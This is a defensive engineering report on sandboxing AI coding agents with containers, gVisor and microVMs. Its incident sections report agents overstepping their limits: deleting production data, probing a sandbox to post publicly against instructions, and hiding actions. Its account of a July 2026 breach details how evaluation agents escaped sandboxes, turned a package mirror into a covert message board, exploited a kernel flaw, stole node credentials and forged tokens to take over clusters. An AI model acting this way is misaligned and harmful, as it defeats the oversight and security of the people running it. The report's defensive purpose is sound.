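# Runtime isolation for AI agents: disposable microVMs and containers without metadata or control-plane access

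## What a runtime for an AI agent has to contain

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a task, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it judges the task finished. A coding agent's main tool is a shell, the text interface for running commands on a computer. The agent uses it to run commands and scripts it wrote itself, as well as a lot of third-party software, usually without anyone reviewing the code first. An isolated runtime, or sandbox, is the environment in which this code runs. It limits what the code can reach, including files, network addresses, credentials and memory.

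Isolation cannot give people the agent they tend to hope for. The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, describes it as one that does what its owner would have done, only quicker, without breaking anything, breaking the law or spending money. A runtime can keep an agent away from a production database, but once it lets the agent in, it cannot distinguish a sensible deletion from a disastrous one.

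Suppose a developer assigns a bug to a coding agent running on their company's cloud cluster. The agent clones the repository (copies the project's code and history), installs the packages it depends on, changes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. This is ordinary work for agents in 2026. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same job to illustrate how developers build such systems.

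The company could avoid most of the danger by removing the agent's shell, but the agent would lose most of its usefulness. An agent that cannot run the tests has to guess whether its fix works, and the tests will not run without the packages. Each step needs something from the runtime, and providing it also introduces a new risk.

| Step | What the runtime has to supply | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
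| Clone the repository | Read access to the code, a writable disk | Text by anyone who ever contributed to the project |
| Install packages | A route to a package registry | Strangers' code, some of which runs during installation |
| Run the tests | A shell, processor time, memory | Execution of code that no person has read |
| Open a pull request | A way to write to the code host | A channel out of the runtime |

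Nothing in the table requires a cloud identity or access to the software that manages the cluster, but on many clusters the agent can get both by default.

### Four sources of harm

The simplest thing a runtime has to contain is the agent's own mistakes. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it. If the agent had been working in a runtime that held only a copy of one project, the developer would have lost only that copy.

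On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment, the test version of the company's system. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched the codebase for a way to do so, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request then deleted the production database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, he objected that the token worked across environments, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the cloud provider's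 interface required no confirmation. The provider, Railway, recovered the data and now holds such deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Stronger isolation of the agent's process would not have prevented the deletion as long as the agent could still read the token and reach the provider over the network.

An agent can also follow instructions in text that its owner only meant it to read, a weakness known as prompt injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a cluster and reads its logs. An attacker who controls one program on the cluster makes it write a log line containing an instruction, such as to shut down another program, and the agent carries it out with its own credentials. Researchers have shown the same kind of attack working against widely used agent software, with the instructions hidden in tool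 descriptions. For the coding agent, the instruction could be in a bug report, a README file or the output of a failing test.

Malicious packages can do harm without manipulating the model, because their code runs directly. In autumn 2025 somebody published postmark-mcp, which posed as a legitimate connector between AI agents and an email service and stole thousands of emails through a single added line of code. Attackers have planted malicious packages in public registries for years, but agents add a new risk because models sometimes invent plausible package names, which attackers can register in advance of an install. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists malware installed through such invented names among the risks of running coding agents.

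The last source is an agent that oversteps its task to finish it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained to work alone for long stretches, that took on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's repository asked for a pull request, and the model followed the repository. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the block, found one, and opened a public pull request, where other participants picked up its method. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. This happened without an attack or a planted instruction. OpenAI paused access and added safeguards, but when it replayed earlier tasks, the safeguards still missed some minor cases. In one, the model logged in to other workloads running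 under its owner's name without good reason, and tried and failed to enter some of its owner's colleagues' workloads.

It is hard to say how often agents do this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its scope and took some step to hide or disguise what it had done. The cases come mostly from METR's own tests and from what developers chose to publish, so the count cannot be used to estimate frequency. METR also says it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

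Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary and says the reason for its hostility does not matter. Podala Narasimha assumes from the outset that the attacker fully controls the agent. Both approaches seem right when designing a runtime, since code that deletes a disk by accident needs the same access as code that deletes it on purpose. Yet in an informal survey that Prasakis ran, largely among professional and university contacts, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users kept their agents in a sandbox.

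### The parts of a cloud cluster

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, allocate memory or send data over the network, so anyone who takes over the kernel can control the whole machine.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. The processes see only their own files and their own list of running programs, and they have a memory quota. All the containers on a machine share the kernel that enforces these limits, so a single flaw in it can give code in one container access to everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware that a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, partly imitates. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the monitor to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with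 most of the imitated devices removed, which lets it start in a fraction of a second.

A cloud cluster runs containers on virtual machines. A company rents these machines, called nodes, from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An orchestrator, most often Kubernetes, decides which node runs which program. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, often with just one container per pod. On every node, a small program called a node agent receives instructions from the orchestrator and passes them to a container engine, which starts and stops the containers. The orchestrator's interface, the node agents and the container engines' control sockets make up the control plane, the set of interfaces used to create, change or delete workloads. A program in the cluster identifies itself to the Kubernetes interface with a service-account token, which Kubernetes places in every pod as a file by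 default.

The provider also adds a metadata service, an address that answers only requests from inside the cloud machine. It returns the machine's settings and temporary credentials for the machine role, the cloud identity that the company has assigned to the node. A node needs some cloud rights to do its work, for instance to fetch container images. In the simplest set-up, containers on the node get the same answers from the service as the node's own software.

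The coding agent runs in a container on a node that is itself a virtual machine. The virtual machine protects the cloud provider and its other customers, but not the company's other programs on the same node. With a single network request, the agent can also reach the metadata service, which gives out the node's credentials, or the control plane, which can start or delete programs across the cluster.

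### Breaking out, and being handed authority

Podala Narasimha's table of threats lists two dangers from untrusted code: the code may exploit a kernel vulnerability, or it may read a token left in its container. These dangers have almost nothing in common, and most of the design of an agent runtime depends on distinguishing them.

Code can break out of its runtime only through an error in the kernel, the virtual machine monitor or their configuration. A separate kernel makes such errors harder to find and exploit, which is the argument for microVMs.

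Code in an agent's runtime can gain authority without exploiting a flaw or escaping. It sends the metadata service a valid request, and the service returns credentials, as it would to any program on the node. The code can then use them on anything the machine role may access. The same request still works from a microVM if the network route is open, and a service-account token on the microVM's disk grants the same access as it did in the container. Stronger virtualisation does not help, but removing the credential, closing the route, or limiting what the credential permits does.

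*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described this pattern long before the cloud, in a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the write and found that the compiler had permission to make it. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. An agent that follows an instruction planted in a log is in the same position. The metadata service is a cruder case because it passes on the node's authority to any program on the node that requests it.

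Of the incidents above, only OpenAI's involved code defeating a barrier. In the others, the agent or package used access that it already had or that was within reach. OpenAI's model got past a network restriction and did not attack the host machine. Prasakis distinguishes a sandbox's boundary with its host from its boundary with every other machine. OpenAI's more serious case, in July 2026, falls on the network side of that distinction: its agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The metadata service and the Kubernetes interface are also reached over the network. A builder who secures only the boundary between guest and host therefore leaves the busier network side open.

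### Confinement and least privilege

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run somebody else's program on private data without letting it pass the data on. Lampson thought total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, was "quite impractical", because it would have to forbid even routine requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. In one example, a program signals to another by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Lampson's rule instead lets a confined program call other programs if each of them is either trusted or confined as well. The operating system's supervisor (roughly, the kernel) cannot be confined, so the user has to trust it.

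Lampson's condition that a trusted program must not help a confined caller to leak information applies rather well to a cluster. A company that runs agents has little choice about trusting the host's kernel or the virtual machine monitor, but it can choose whether to trust the metadata service and the control plane. Those two are designed to help their callers, which conflicts with Lampson's condition.

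Lampson also set aside the problem of a program that keeps every secret but does its job badly. Confinement does not address this, and he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program itself. Bad output does leave evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves none. A colleague can catch mistakes in the coding agent's pull request by reading it before it takes effect, but nobody read the request that deleted PocketOS's database before it went through.

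Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Under least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, including one that nobody foresaw. Under least common mechanism, users should share as little of the system as possible, since anything shared, such as the kernel under fifty containers, is a potential path from one user to another. Under fail-safe defaults, access starts at nothing and each permission must be justified.

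The coding agent's first configuration therefore includes a writable copy of one repository, a route to the package registry, a way to propose changes to that repository, limits on memory and processor time, and a route to the model if the agent's loop runs inside the runtime. It includes no machine role, no service-account token, and no path to the metadata service or the control plane. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings to be weighed case by case. The route to the package registry needs the most careful weighing because it brings in code from people the company doesn't know, but the agent cannot run the tests without it.

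## How agents went from sandboxes to cluster control in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work in groups. Agents running on these models left their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Six days after that activity ended, agents in the same research environment took control of an OpenAI cluster.

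The technical report on the incident from OpenAI covers what the agents did on both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, covers the company's own side, including how the agents got in and moved between machines. The two companies differ on some details, such as how many machines were compromised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, examines how the agents coordinated.

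Much of the pressure on the sandbox came from tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had also switched off its product filters to measure the models at full strength. But the earliest escape attempts, in May, came during a routine office task. An agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, and it started attacking the one service it could reach. A company's coding agent will run into tasks like that fairly often.

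### The package mirror

OpenAI gave every run its own container, with a shell, Python and a way to install packages, and controlled the network separately. The runs in this incident had no direct internet access. They got packages from a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. The mirror was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. This arrangement is sensible, and the coding agent from the previous section would probably get its packages the same way.

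Many of the runs logged in to the mirror with the same credential, which let them write as well as read. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in the mirror asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and over the following weeks the mirror became a message board. The agents exploited no vulnerability. Each run had a private container, but all the runs shared a disk through the mirror, so every agent could reach every other. Read-only access would have closed this channel. Separate credentials alone would not have been enough, because when OpenAI later removed the shared credential, agents rebuilt the board by putting messages in folder names.

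By 26 May, agents were also making the mirror fetch things from the internet for them. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly. A month later, the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They ran their own commands on the mirror until their traffic knocked it offline on 4 July. Responders had traced an alert to the evaluation on 27 June but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again, through a different flaw in the same product.

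The next day, an agent gained root access (full rights over a machine) on the virtual machine that hosted its container. A second agent did the same and then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, so the agent connected through the mirror instead.

The container failed as a boundary, but agents had reached the internet through the package mirror a day before anyone had root on the virtual machine. Putting each run in a microVM would have made the container escape harder but left the route through the mirror open. To close it, OpenAI needed a filter that let the mirror contact only the package registries, running on a machine the mirror could not reconfigure. Runs that installed no packages did not need the mirror.

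### From one worker to several clusters

On their way to Hugging Face, the agents used a container on Modal, a company that runs other people's code in the cloud, as a base. A Modal customer had published an application for a security benchmark called CyberGym without requiring callers to log in. On 9 July, agents became root inside that customer's container and began sending traffic from it. OpenAI quotes a confirmation that Modal's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The flaw was in the customer's application, and Modal's isolation limited the damage to one container.

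On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them to the message board. The credentials let agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically. One malicious dataset made a worker, the program that does the processing, return its settings, which included production credentials. Another made a worker run a command at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

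Hugging Face has since closed the code paths that the datasets used. But operators of a service that opens strangers' files should expect one of those files to take over the program that opens it, just as operators of a coding agent should expect it to encounter a bad package. The takeover was damaging because of what the worker had access to. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), which goes through Hugging Face's timeline step by step, points out that the first leak involved no code execution, since the credentials could be read from the worker's environment. A worker with no stored secrets would have leaked very little.

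The worker could also reach the metadata service, which returned temporary credentials for the machine role. The agent used these to identify itself to the Kubernetes interface as the node. It then requested and received tokens, valid for 24 hours, for a storage driver, which is software that connects disks to pods. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, so the agent created a privileged pod, with most of a container's restrictions lifted and the node's file system attached. This gave the agent root access to the node.

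Blocking the worker's access to the metadata service would have denied the agent the node's identity. Later, either a narrower role for the storage driver or a rule against privileged pods would have stopped it from creating the pod. trackr.live considers the driver's role the most damaging of these mistakes. The agent spread from that first node to eleven, using pods that restarted themselves, so deleting them would not have ended the intrusion. OpenAI confirms root access on "at least one" production node.

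Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. One of Hugging Face's production Secrets held 136 keys. The agents took several credentials from the cluster's Secrets, including one with full administrator rights for an internal connector that several clusters shared. Hugging Face wrote that the agent held those rights on two clusters within one second of each other. OpenAI describes more limited access. In its account, agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which they used to list its contents, and a privileged pod in another. In both accounts, one credential was enough to cross from cluster to cluster, and separate credentials with smaller roles would have kept the intruder in the first cluster.

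According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. It may have taken longer. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the attack, reports that the agent was exploring Kubernetes at 10:10 UTC on 11 July, six hours before the first command that OpenAI could confirm.

The agents also took a signing key that Hugging Face's services used to issue identity tokens. Anyone with the key could make valid tokens, and agents used one such token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file. Encrypting the key would not have protected it, according to trackr.live, because Kubernetes decrypts a Secret for any caller with permission to read it, and by then the agent had permission. A safer design is a separate service that signs tokens and never releases the key. That service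 has to check what it signs, or an intruder can send it forged tokens to sign.

Agents used a stolen key for Hugging Face's private network to enroll the container they had taken over at Modal as if it were one of Hugging Face's own machines. From there they got around the network restrictions on the company's source code and downloaded four private repositories. Tailscale, which makes the network software, says workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With federation, a program proves its identity each time it connects, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

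Once code was running on the worker, the agents mostly made requests that the cluster had been configured to grant. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the escalation into twelve steps, starting with the malicious dataset. In ten of them, the agent read something, and in the other two it made tokens from what it had read. Delinea sells security products in this area, but its count fits what both companies reported.

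### Boundaries that held

A GPT-5.6 agent on another Hugging Face worker also collected node credentials from the metadata service. These let it read its own node and pod, but Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read Secrets, as it should for node credentials. Such limits do not help much if a node can request a more powerful identity, as an agent elsewhere had done when it used a node's identity to obtain the storage driver's tokens.

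Hugging Face's build system also kept the agents' changes out of production. On 13 July the agents used a stolen key to change a private repository and open a draft pull request, which triggered an automated workflow that sent a signal out over the network. The pull request was closed without a merge, and trackr.live credits a policy that stopped malicious edits to the build scripts when the scripts ran. The coding agent in this report's example can also open pull requests, so its owner needs a check at the point where build scripts run.

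The damage to Hugging Face's users was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said that the company's container images and published packages were clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggested that they contained cybersecurity tests. It is hard to credit the boundaries alone, because the agents were looking for test answers, and an intruder with the same access who was intent on sabotage could have done far more damage.

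Luck also played a part at OpenAI. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one they controlled, to try to get the target machine in their own test to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any workload ran the replacement.

### OpenAI's own cluster, 19 July

On 19 July, agents noticed that a node was running a version of Linux with a recent, publicly known flaw. They adapted a published exploit, escaped a container belonging to the mirror, and became root on the node. This was the clearest kernel failure in the affair, though OpenAI says the events of that day did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

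In a separate run on the same day, agents using a different internal model found key material and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's cache readable without logging in. They used it to make themselves administrators of the mirror again. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, notes that the clean-up after the first compromise had left behind what was needed to repeat it. OpenAI had not taken the basic steps of replacing the signing key and discarding the old storage.

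The agents then gained cluster-admin rights on OpenAI's managed Kubernetes cluster, which let them do anything in it. They also obtained tokens for the services that stored OpenAI's secrets, managed its cloud identities and ran its automated builds. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it inward, and this may have exposed part of the research infrastructure. At 17:34 UTC an agent solved its assigned challenge with the kind of exploit the test was meant to measure. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

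A patched kernel would have blocked the escape, and a virtual machine around the mirror would have added another barrier behind it, but neither would necessarily have protected the secrets. In OpenAI's chronology, the agents were reading the secrets at 14:43, before they became root through the kernel flaw at 15:59. They used cloud credentials to read them, after stealing build tokens from the disk of a worker they had already compromised. Keeping such tokens off the workers and limiting how many secrets each token could open would have been surer protection.

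### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI shut ExploitGym down and began restricting the environment around it. It required every workload in the container service to run in a microVM. It initially denied all outbound network traffic from these workloads, blocked their access to the mirror, and later removed the mirror from the service. It also deleted the private links to a web cache that had let some workloads browse, and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards.

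Of these changes, only the microVM requirement strengthens the boundary between a run and its host. It would have made the container escapes of 9 July harder, but it would not have covered the escape of 19 July, which was from the mirror's container rather than a run's. Removing the mirror eliminated that container, the message board and the main route to the internet, so it looks like the most effective change on the list.

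Few companies could copy it, because their agents need to install packages. OpenAI's longer-term design is a more useful model. High-risk workloads sit behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that becomes root in its sandbox can rewrite the rules there but not those in the infrastructure. These workloads have no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for the jobs that need it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services so that none of them gives agents an easier way around these controls. It has also added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, as the agents did on 19 July when they created the load balancers.

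Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its admission controls, the rules that determine which pods a cluster will accept.

### A new threat or an old mistake

OpenAI calls the capabilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape". It describes the incident as the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation, and says organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers went further, seeing the incident as the first real instance of the loss of control that AI researchers had long worried about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

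Horatau, a security engineer, was less impressed, calling it "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI took a model that was good at finding vulnerabilities, told it to persist, and put it in an environment where every run could reach one shared service with internet access. Browser makers have assumed for years that their sandboxes will be breached, so they build further barriers behind them. Horatau thinks OpenAI had not made that assumption, and that almost everything it reports as a capability of the model came from the model and the environment together.

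Horatau's reading explains much of what happened. Setting up the message board took no skill beyond leaving a file where others would look. A human intruder could have used the storage driver's permissions, the shared connector and the leftover signing key just as well. Horatau's reading also fits the remedies, since OpenAI says that least privilege, segregation and strong authentication remain as vital as ever.

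This reading has more trouble explaining the first week of July. OpenAI discovered the compromise of its mirror, rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the known paths. A competent team would do roughly the same, and these steps would probably have held off most human intruders for longer. The agents escaped again within two days through a flaw that JFrog did not know about. They also shared what they learned, so a credential found in one run was soon in use in another. The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* contains 17,613 logged actions over five days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them fell on 11 July, the day the agents moved into Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI's reading explains this speed and persistence much better, but it can make the outcome sound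 less avoidable than it was, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in that impression.

The two readings do not really conflict for someone building a runtime. Horatau is right about which boundaries were missing, and OpenAI is right that an attacker of this kind will find a missing boundary quickly. A shared credential that might have gone unnoticed for years in an ordinary company was found within weeks here. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that some experts go further and think tests of the most capable models may need air-gapped environments, with no connection to outside networks. Air-gapping could work for an evaluation, but not for an agent whose job ends with a pull request on somebody else's server.

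A company's coding agent is also much less likely to try any of this. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that such infrastructure attacks could fall to under 1% of their earlier rate when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product. A company that runs agents thousands of times a day would still want the boundaries to contain the remaining attacks, and to contain malicious packages, which instructions to the model cannot restrain.

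Given the incident, the coding agent's configuration should also make its access to the package mirror read-only, with a credential that no other run shares. A control outside the mirror should restrict where the mirror can connect. The table lists the other missing controls, including those for the cluster around the agent.

| Step | Boundary that failed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes through the mirror | Between one run and another | Read-only access to the mirror, a separate credential for each run |
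| Agents reach the internet through the mirror | Between the research environment and the internet | An independent filter on the mirror's own traffic |
| Agents become root on the virtual machine under their containers | Between container and host | A separate kernel for each run |
| A malicious dataset exposes a worker's credentials, then runs code | Between users' files and production systems | An isolated worker with no stored secrets |
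| The worker obtains the machine role's credentials | Between pod and node identity | No route from the pod to the metadata service |
| An agent obtains the storage driver's tokens and creates a privileged pod | Between node and control plane | Limits on token requests, a narrower role for the driver, a rule against privileged pods |
| A shared connector opens further clusters | Between clusters | Separate credentials for each cluster, with smaller roles |
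| Agents forge identity tokens | Between the cluster and the services that trust its tokens | A signing service that keeps the key and checks each request |
| Agents leave the mirror's container on 19 July | Between container and node | A patched kernel, a virtual machine around the mirror |
| Agents regain control of the mirror with leftover key material | Between an old compromise and the rebuilt service | A new signing key, clean storage |
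| Agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets | Between a worker and the company's cloud account | No build tokens on workers, access to fewer secrets for each credential |

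## Choosing between a container, a user-space kernel and a microVM

After the July escapes, OpenAI put every run in a microVM. A company with a coding agent has two simpler options. It can keep the ordinary container and tighten its settings, or run the container under gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google that works as an ordinary program on the host. All three can start from the same container image, and the agent runs the same commands in each. They differ in the software that handles the agent's requests, which is also what an attacker has to defeat.

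### Opening a file

Suppose the agent runs the project's tests, and one test opens a file called settings.json. The test cannot read the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to a kernel, with the file's name and the kind of access it needs. If the kernel allows the access, it returns a number that the test uses for later reads.

In a container, the call goes to the host's kernel, where a system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, checks it first. The filter can block a type of call entirely or only when it has certain numeric arguments, but it can't check a file's name, and it has to allow file-opening calls because almost nothing works without them. The kernel then looks up the name using the container's namespaces, which give each container its own list of files, processes and network connections. It finds the settings.json in the agent's copy of the repository,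 and the test has no name it could use to reach the host's own files. Control groups cap the container's memory and processor time, and the memory the kernel uses for the file counts towards the memory cap.

In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) call the system-call filter the most important of a container's security boundaries, but a strict filter breaks programs that need the calls it blocks. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 in 2015. A coding agent installs whatever the project depends on, so its filter has to allow many calls. Blocking rarely used calls is still worthwhile, because they probably contain more of the bugs.

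Under gVisor the test makes the same call, but gVisor intercepts it. gVisor has its own code for looking up names, checking permissions and tracking open files, written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of Linux. If the file is on the host's disk, gVisor opens it with its own call to the host kernel, and a filter restricts gVisor to a short list of such calls. The filter can be much stricter than a container's because it only has to allow the calls gVisor needs, whatever the agent installs. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over gVisor and another to reach the host. However, some programs depend on Linux features that gVisor imitates poorly or not at all.

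In a microVM, the call goes to the guest's kernel, a real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the file is already in the guest's memory, the call never leaves the guest. Otherwise, the guest's kernel requests numbered blocks from its virtual disk. The processor pauses the guest and returns control to KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM passes the request to the monitor. The monitor reads the blocks from a file on the host. The request contains block numbers and no file names, so the monitor needs no code to look up names or check file permissions.

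To get from the guest to the host, an attacker needs a flaw in the monitor, KVM, or another part of the host kernel that handles the guest's data, such as the networking code.

The separate kernel also has a practical advantage for coding agents. Many projects start a database in a container before they run their tests. An agent in an ordinary container often needs extra rights on the host to do that, and those rights can undo the isolation. In a microVM, the agent can be root and start its own containers without extra rights on the host. Agache and colleagues write that virtualisation removes the need to trade off kernel features against security.

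### Firecracker's few devices

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's programs. Amazon wanted a stronger boundary around each program, but ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start and use too much memory for a large server that might hold 8,000 of the smallest programs.

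Most of the saving came from leaving out features. QEMU, the monitor that many Linux virtual machines use, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020 and could emulate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB ports. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, another language that prevents many memory errors. It offered a network card, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, which took fewer than 50 lines of code. It has gained a few devices since then, but the list is still short. The 2020 version could not boot Windows, which matters little to an agent that works on Linux.

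Firecracker also gives the guest a virtual disk instead of a shared folder. Agache and colleagues chose this for security. To share a folder, the host has to run file-system code on the guest's behalf, and file systems are large and complicated. With a virtual disk, that code runs in the guest.

With a minimal guest kernel, Firecracker started a customer's program in under 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MB of memory per microVM beyond the guest's own needs. One host could create 150 microVMs a second. A coding agent that runs a large test suite may need several gigabytes of memory, so the extra 5 MB is negligible. A later section covers how much microVMs slow the work itself.

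Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a program called the jailer prepares a sandbox for that process before the guest starts. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) describes the current jailer, which starts as root because creating a sandbox requires it. The jailer sets up a restricted file system, namespaces, control groups and an unprivileged user account, then gives up its root privileges and becomes the Firecracker process. An attacker who takes over Firecracker therefore controls an unprivileged process in a nearly empty directory. In the 2020 version, a filter limited that process to 24 system calls.

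The jailer can have flaws too. In 2026 Amazon fixed one that affected only ARM machines, in a step the jailer ran while it was still root. An attacker who comes through the monitor still has to get past the jailer, but the jailer is not guaranteed to stop them.

Guests on one machine also share its processor, and a program can sometimes infer another program's data from small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues recommend several measures against this, including turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at the same time, and stopping the host from merging identical pages of memory. Amazon does both on its own service, but Agache and colleagues accept that operators in less demanding settings may decide the protection isn't worth the loss of speed.

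### Putting a pod in a virtual machine

Firecracker replaces QEMU, but it does not download container images or take instructions from Kubernetes. Kata Containers, an open-source project, connects Firecracker to Kubernetes. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* presents Kata and similar tools as a way to keep the familiar container workflow while adding a separate kernel.

A pod's specification can name a runtime class, which determines how the node starts the pod. For an ordinary pod, the container engine calls runc, a small program that sets up namespaces and control groups on the host. For a Kata pod, the engine calls Kata, which starts a virtual machine with its own kernel and a small helper program. Kata attaches the container image to the virtual machine, and the helper starts the pod's containers inside. Those containers share the virtual machine's kernel, but the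 rest of the node does not use it. Two coding agents in one pod would have only a container boundary between them, so each task needs its own pod.

A pod that runs under Kata is still a normal pod to the rest of the cluster. An administrator can switch an existing agent to Kata by changing one line of its pod specification, and the pod will keep its service-account token.

Kata works with several monitors, including QEMU and Firecracker, and the choice of monitor affects security and convenience. With QEMU, Kata can give the guest its container image as a shared folder. Firecracker doesn't support shared folders, so the node has to store images as virtual disks, which takes more work to set up.

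Kata also needs a node that can run virtual machines. Most cloud nodes are already virtual machines, and only some allow another one inside them (nested virtualisation). The alternative is to rent a whole physical server (bare metal), which is what Amazon uses for Lambda. Bare metal removes a layer of software that also acts as a security boundary. Code that escapes a nested microVM is still inside the cloud provider's virtual machine, but on bare metal it reaches the physical server. gVisor runs on ordinary nodes, which is often the main reason to choose it.

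### Sandboxes on a laptop

Many developers run a coding agent on their laptop, where they can use the operating system's sandboxes for single programs. These sandboxes are meant to let people run software from dubious sources without risking widespread damage (Krzyzanowski, 2020, *Application Sandboxing*). On macOS, Seatbelt applies rules about file and network access to a program and everything it starts. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program in new namespaces, and Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files and network ports. These tools leave the agent on the laptop's kernel, so they are about as strong as a container. They suit an agent whose owner is watching it and is mainly worried about mistakes. A rule that allowed writes only in the project's folder would have prevented the deletion of a developer's home directory described at the start of this report.

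### Settings that undo the isolation

A few common settings can remove most of the isolation these designs provide. People usually turn these settings on to solve a specific problem, such as getting a build tool to work, and then leave them on.

| Setting | Where it matters | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Containers above all | Lifts most restrictions and gives access to the host's devices. Kata can also pass those devices into the guest, unless the administrator turns this off |
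| Host mounts | All three | The agent can read a directory on the host and, if the mount is writable, change it |
| Host networking | Containers and gVisor | A container can reach services that listen only inside the node. gVisor's version also sends network calls to the host's kernel |
| Shared folders | MicroVMs | The guest can reach the host's files, and a program on the host has to process its requests |
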